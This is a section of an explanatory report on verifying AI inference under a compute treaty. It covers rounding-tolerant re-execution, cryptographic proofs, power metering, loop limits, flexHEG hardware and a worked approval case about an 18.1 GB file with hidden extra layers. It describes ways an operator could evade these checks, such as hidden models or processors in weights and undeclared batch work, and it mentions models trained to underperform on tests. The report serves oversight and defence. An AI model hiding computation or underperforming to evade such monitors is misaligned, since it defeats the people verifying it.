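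### Telling tampering from rounding

As in training, rounding can make two honest runs give slightly different numbers. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and from there the texts diverge. A dishonest operator could therefore blame rounding for the output of a different model.

One solution is to measure how far the results differ. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a trusted machine reads the operator's text and picks its own next token at each position, using the same random seed. An honest operator's tokens nearly always match. With 300 tokens of output, the method ranked a run with weights secretly rounded to 4 bits as more suspicious than an honest run over 99.9% of the time. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) hashes values from inside the network, using a hash that changes only a little when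 the values do. *IMMACULATE* (2026) compares each run with an ideal one at full precision. Rounding errors stay within a predictable range, and the differences caused by a substituted model usually fall outside it.

Any tolerance for rounding also gives a dishonest operator room to make small changes undetected. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) measures this for quantized files that inspectors rebuild from the original weights. Honest rebuilds on different processors didn't match exactly, and changes below a certain size couldn't be distinguished from these harmless differences. For one 4-bit format, the harmless differences varied about tenfold depending on the machines compared.

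Cankaya's solution is to remove the differences. In tests with unmodified software, Cankaya got results that were identical to the last bit when the following stayed the same:

- the model of chip
- the software versions
- the weights, in the exact format used
- the way the work was divided among chips
- the batch size, which is the number of texts that the chips process together.

The only exception was some code for quantized models, which adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. In one test on an attention block of Qwen3-4B, all 71 million intermediate values matched. A verifier with the right records can therefore require an exact match without owning the same chips. *EigenAI* (2026) uses the same principle to settle disputes between operators and customers.

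Exact comparison can reveal undeclared work. If an operator adds secret texts to a batch, the larger batch often changes how the chips round numbers when processing the declared ones. However, batches of four and five texts sometimes gave the same results, and batch size stopped mattering for prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that some software, including vLLM and SGLang, offers modes in which batch size never affects the results. These modes make re-execution simpler but remove this way of detecting undeclared work.

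An exact match shows that the declared weights turned the recorded input into the recorded output, but not what those weights compute. If they contain a hidden processor, the trusted machine runs it too, and the results still match.

### Proofs that don't reveal the weights

Re-execution requires a trusted machine with access to the weights. With a cryptographic proof of inference, anyone can check a reply without having the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that works like a hash and ties the developer to one set of weights. The operator then attaches to a reply a proof that the committed weights produce it from the given prompt. A proof that also reveals nothing about the weights is called zero-knowledge.

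Checking can take much less computation than repeating the work. Suppose an operator multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the operator claims 51 instead of 50. The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3. Multiplying the second matrix by this pair gives (28, 38), and multiplying the first matrix by that gives (104, 236). Multiplying the claimed product by (2, 3) gives (104, 239), so the claim is wrong. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, while the product itself takes about 69 billion. Proof systems use related random checks on the whole network, and add cryptography so that the checker doesn't need the matrices.

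Producing the proof takes the most computation. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still called such proofs infeasible for large models (*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*). But in November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which can prove replies from Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them per token. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) proved complete replies from models with around 30 billion weights on a single chip. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to cover models as companies already serve them, without changing their arithmetic.

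For comparison, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested small models on an ordinary processor:

| Source of the figure | Model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion weights | 16 tokens | 526 seconds, without a GPU |
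| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B | One run with zkLLM | 388 seconds |
| Song | Qwen3-0.6B | One test case | 450 seconds |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| Anthropic | Llama 4 Maverick | A 1,024-token request | About 9 seconds of chip time, in batches |

These proofs still take far more computation than inference. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that FlashProve takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Solberg puts the overhead of Sable at 41 to 50 times. If an approver asked for proofs of one randomly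 chosen reply in every thousand, an overhead of 72 times would add about 7% to the total chip time. The approver would then be as likely to miss something as with re-execution.

Proof systems differ in what they check. Solberg points out that FlashProve, by default, checks only the one token that follows a text. Sable checks every generated token, including the random choices and the point where the reply stops. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. Both systems also replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's version had the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. The approver therefore has to test and approve the whole-number version, because the proofs apply to that version.

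Like an exact match in re-execution, a valid proof establishes that the declared weights produced the reply. It does not show whether the operator also ran work that it never declared.

### Metering the chips

Undeclared work leaves no record from which the approver could rerun it, so the approver has to look for it in what the chips consume. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator registers every job and the verifier confirms a sample of the entries. Both then add up the chip time to see whether enough is unaccounted for to make a violation possible.

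In the earlier example, sixteen H100s run a 70-billion-weight model for a week. At full speed they could process about 71 billion tokens. If the records show only 25 billion, the operator might have used the remaining capacity to run a forbidden model. But chips often wait for data from memory while they generate text, so an honest operator could easily produce the same gap of 46 billion tokens. The approver needs a good estimate of how fast an honest run would be, and Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem.

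The approver can also compare the counts with the declared purpose. Replies on OpenRouter average about 600 tokens, so if a customer-service chatbot writes half a million tokens per reply, the operator should have to explain why. The same applies if the chatbot runs most heavily when no customers are online.

A chip's electric current can be measured without relying on the operator's records. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current with a coil around the chip's power cable, then trained a detector only on the permitted work, inference and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, it caught all 188 training episodes, typically within 3 seconds.

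The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, so a large data centre would need a quick way to follow them up. The method also depends on the reference recording containing only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors make that recording, the detector can learn to accept training. Kimpson didn't test whether the detector can distinguish two checkpoints of the same architecture, but it probably can't.

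Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. If 128 chips each write 1,000 tokens per second, at 17 bits per token, their output is about 270 kilobytes per second. The gradients for a 70-billion-weight model are 140 gigabytes, so sending them once at that speed would take six days. Ordinary training across several groups of chips exchanges gradients at every step. Compression would help a dishonest operator somewhat, but the limit would still make large training runs much harder while leaving text generation almost unaffected. The limit doesn't prevent training that fits within a single group.

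### Limits on the loop

Other limits reduce what a hidden program could do even if nobody finds it:

| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| A maximum number of tokens per run and per user | Long calculations whose steps depend on one another |
| Clearing all working memory between requests | Calculations that continue from one request to the next |
| Accepting only listed tokens as input | Soft prompts, saved caches and special tokens that start a hidden program |
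| Accepting only file formats that store numbers | Programs in the model file, such as *Doom on ONNX* |
| Keeping the weights read-only and hashing them again after the run | Training that changes the declared weights |

An approver can confirm most of these by reading the software around the network. The file format matters because opening a file in PyTorch's traditional checkpoint format can run code, while the newer safetensors format stores only numbers and their labels.

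A token limit is useful against hidden processors but does little against hidden language models. With 4,096 tokens per run, Percepta's interpreter could carry out about 800 instructions, enough for only a very small task, and QwenPU couldn't finish a single character of its story. LM², which needs one token per character, could still write about 4,000 characters, and a forbidden model in the approved architecture could answer most questions.

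Even if the memory is cleared, users can copy a result from one reply into the next prompt, so the approver still needs to count tokens across related requests.

### A processor that enforces the rules

Someone also has to make sure the operator doesn't remove the limits after the inspectors leave. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would give this job to a second processor beside each AI chip, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and everything else, see the data and instructions passing in both directions, and be able to block them.

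In principle, the guarantee processor could refuse weights whose hash isn't on an approved list, count operations, or stop the chip when its licence runs out. The parties to an agreement could change the rules by signing an update together. The guarantee processor could require a new update every three months, say, and block the chip if none arrived. A sealed enclosure would protect both processors. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it.

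In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) compare several ways to build such guarantees. New software would be the quickest option, but it would rely on the chips' existing security. A more secure option is to replace an existing server's network card with one that contains a guarantee processor, so that data has to pass through it. Building the processor into new AI chips would be the most secure, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that these chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI development after the manufacturer starts work. If work began now, that would happen between 2030 and 2034.

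None of this is ready for an approver to use. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, and Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be designed and tested in under two years. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around such devices until much more research is done. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple want governments to fund that research through a dedicated public programme. The research can at least draw on a growing field, as over 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) on verifying AI systems.

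A working flexHEG would establish that a rule applied throughout the run only if a program can check that rule. A program can check that the run uses only weights with a given hash, but not that those weights contain no hidden program. A program can also test a model's abilities, but Petrie and colleagues say that making such tests reliable against models trained to underperform is a very difficult open problem.

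### A worked decision: the 18.1 GB "0.8B chat model"

Suppose a company asks to run a "0.8B chat model" on one server for a week. The request falls under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which bans new models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The model file is 18.1 gigabytes.

The approver starts by checking the file's identity. Its hash doesn't match any on the list of existing models. The company says it fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is on the list. Fine-tuning changes the hash, so the mismatch isn't a reason to refuse yet.

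The inspectors next check the company's fine-tuning record, and every segment they re-run matches it. But the last checkpoint in the record has 24 layers, and the submitted file has 64. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't add layers, so somebody changed the file after the recorded training ended.

The file's size confirms that the change was large. At 16 bits each, 0.8 billion weights take up 1.6 gigabytes. Even at 64 bits they would take up only 6.4 gigabytes, so higher precision can't explain the file's size. The file holds about 9 billion numbers, and its labels show 5,632 numbers per token instead of Qwen's 1,024, plus 8,192 unfamiliar tokens. The roughly 8.2 billion extra numbers could hold a model ten times as large as the declared one. A model of that size would pass 10^24 FLOP after training on about 20 trillion tokens, a realistic amount. The approver can't rule out a forbidden model, and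 asks the company what the extra layers do.

The company answers that they contain a small story generator, compiled into the network as in LM². To let the approver check this, the company hands over the story generator, its training record and the compiler. The approver uses them to rebuild the file from the fine-tuned checkpoint. If the rebuilt file's hash matches the original's, the approver knows where every number came from.

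Loop limits can't replace this explanation. A limit of 4,096 tokens per conversation suits a chat model and would severely restrict a hidden processor, but a hidden language model could still answer questions within it. The approver still sets the limit, clears the memory between conversations, and asks for the small program that decides when to start a story.

Suppose the company expects a million conversations in the week. Re-running a random sample of 3,000 gives a 95% chance of catching the company if it substitutes another model in at least 0.1% of conversations. If the conversations average 6,000 tokens, re-running the sample takes one H100 about five and a half minutes at full speed. Proving every conversation would take far too much computation, over 5,000 days of GPU time at the 450 seconds that Song reports for a slightly smaller model. Neither method would have revealed the story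 generator, because the trusted machine would have produced the same stories.

The decision then depends on what the company can show:

| Decision | Grounds |
|---|---|
| Approve the file | The company corrects its declaration to include the story generator, the rebuilt file has the same hash, and the approver's tests find nothing forbidden. The approval covers this hash, with the loop limits and sampling above. |
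| Approve something narrower | The company can't share the compiler or only needs a chat model. It may run the fine-tuned checkpoint with 24 layers, whose history the inspectors have checked, or the original Qwen3.5-0.8B. |
| Refuse | The company insists that the 18.1 GB file is an ordinary chat model, or the rebuilt file doesn't match and nobody can explain the difference. |

The draft agreement doesn't forbid story generators. A refusal would mean that the company had asked for approval of 8.2 billion numbers without explaining them, not that the approver had found a forbidden program.
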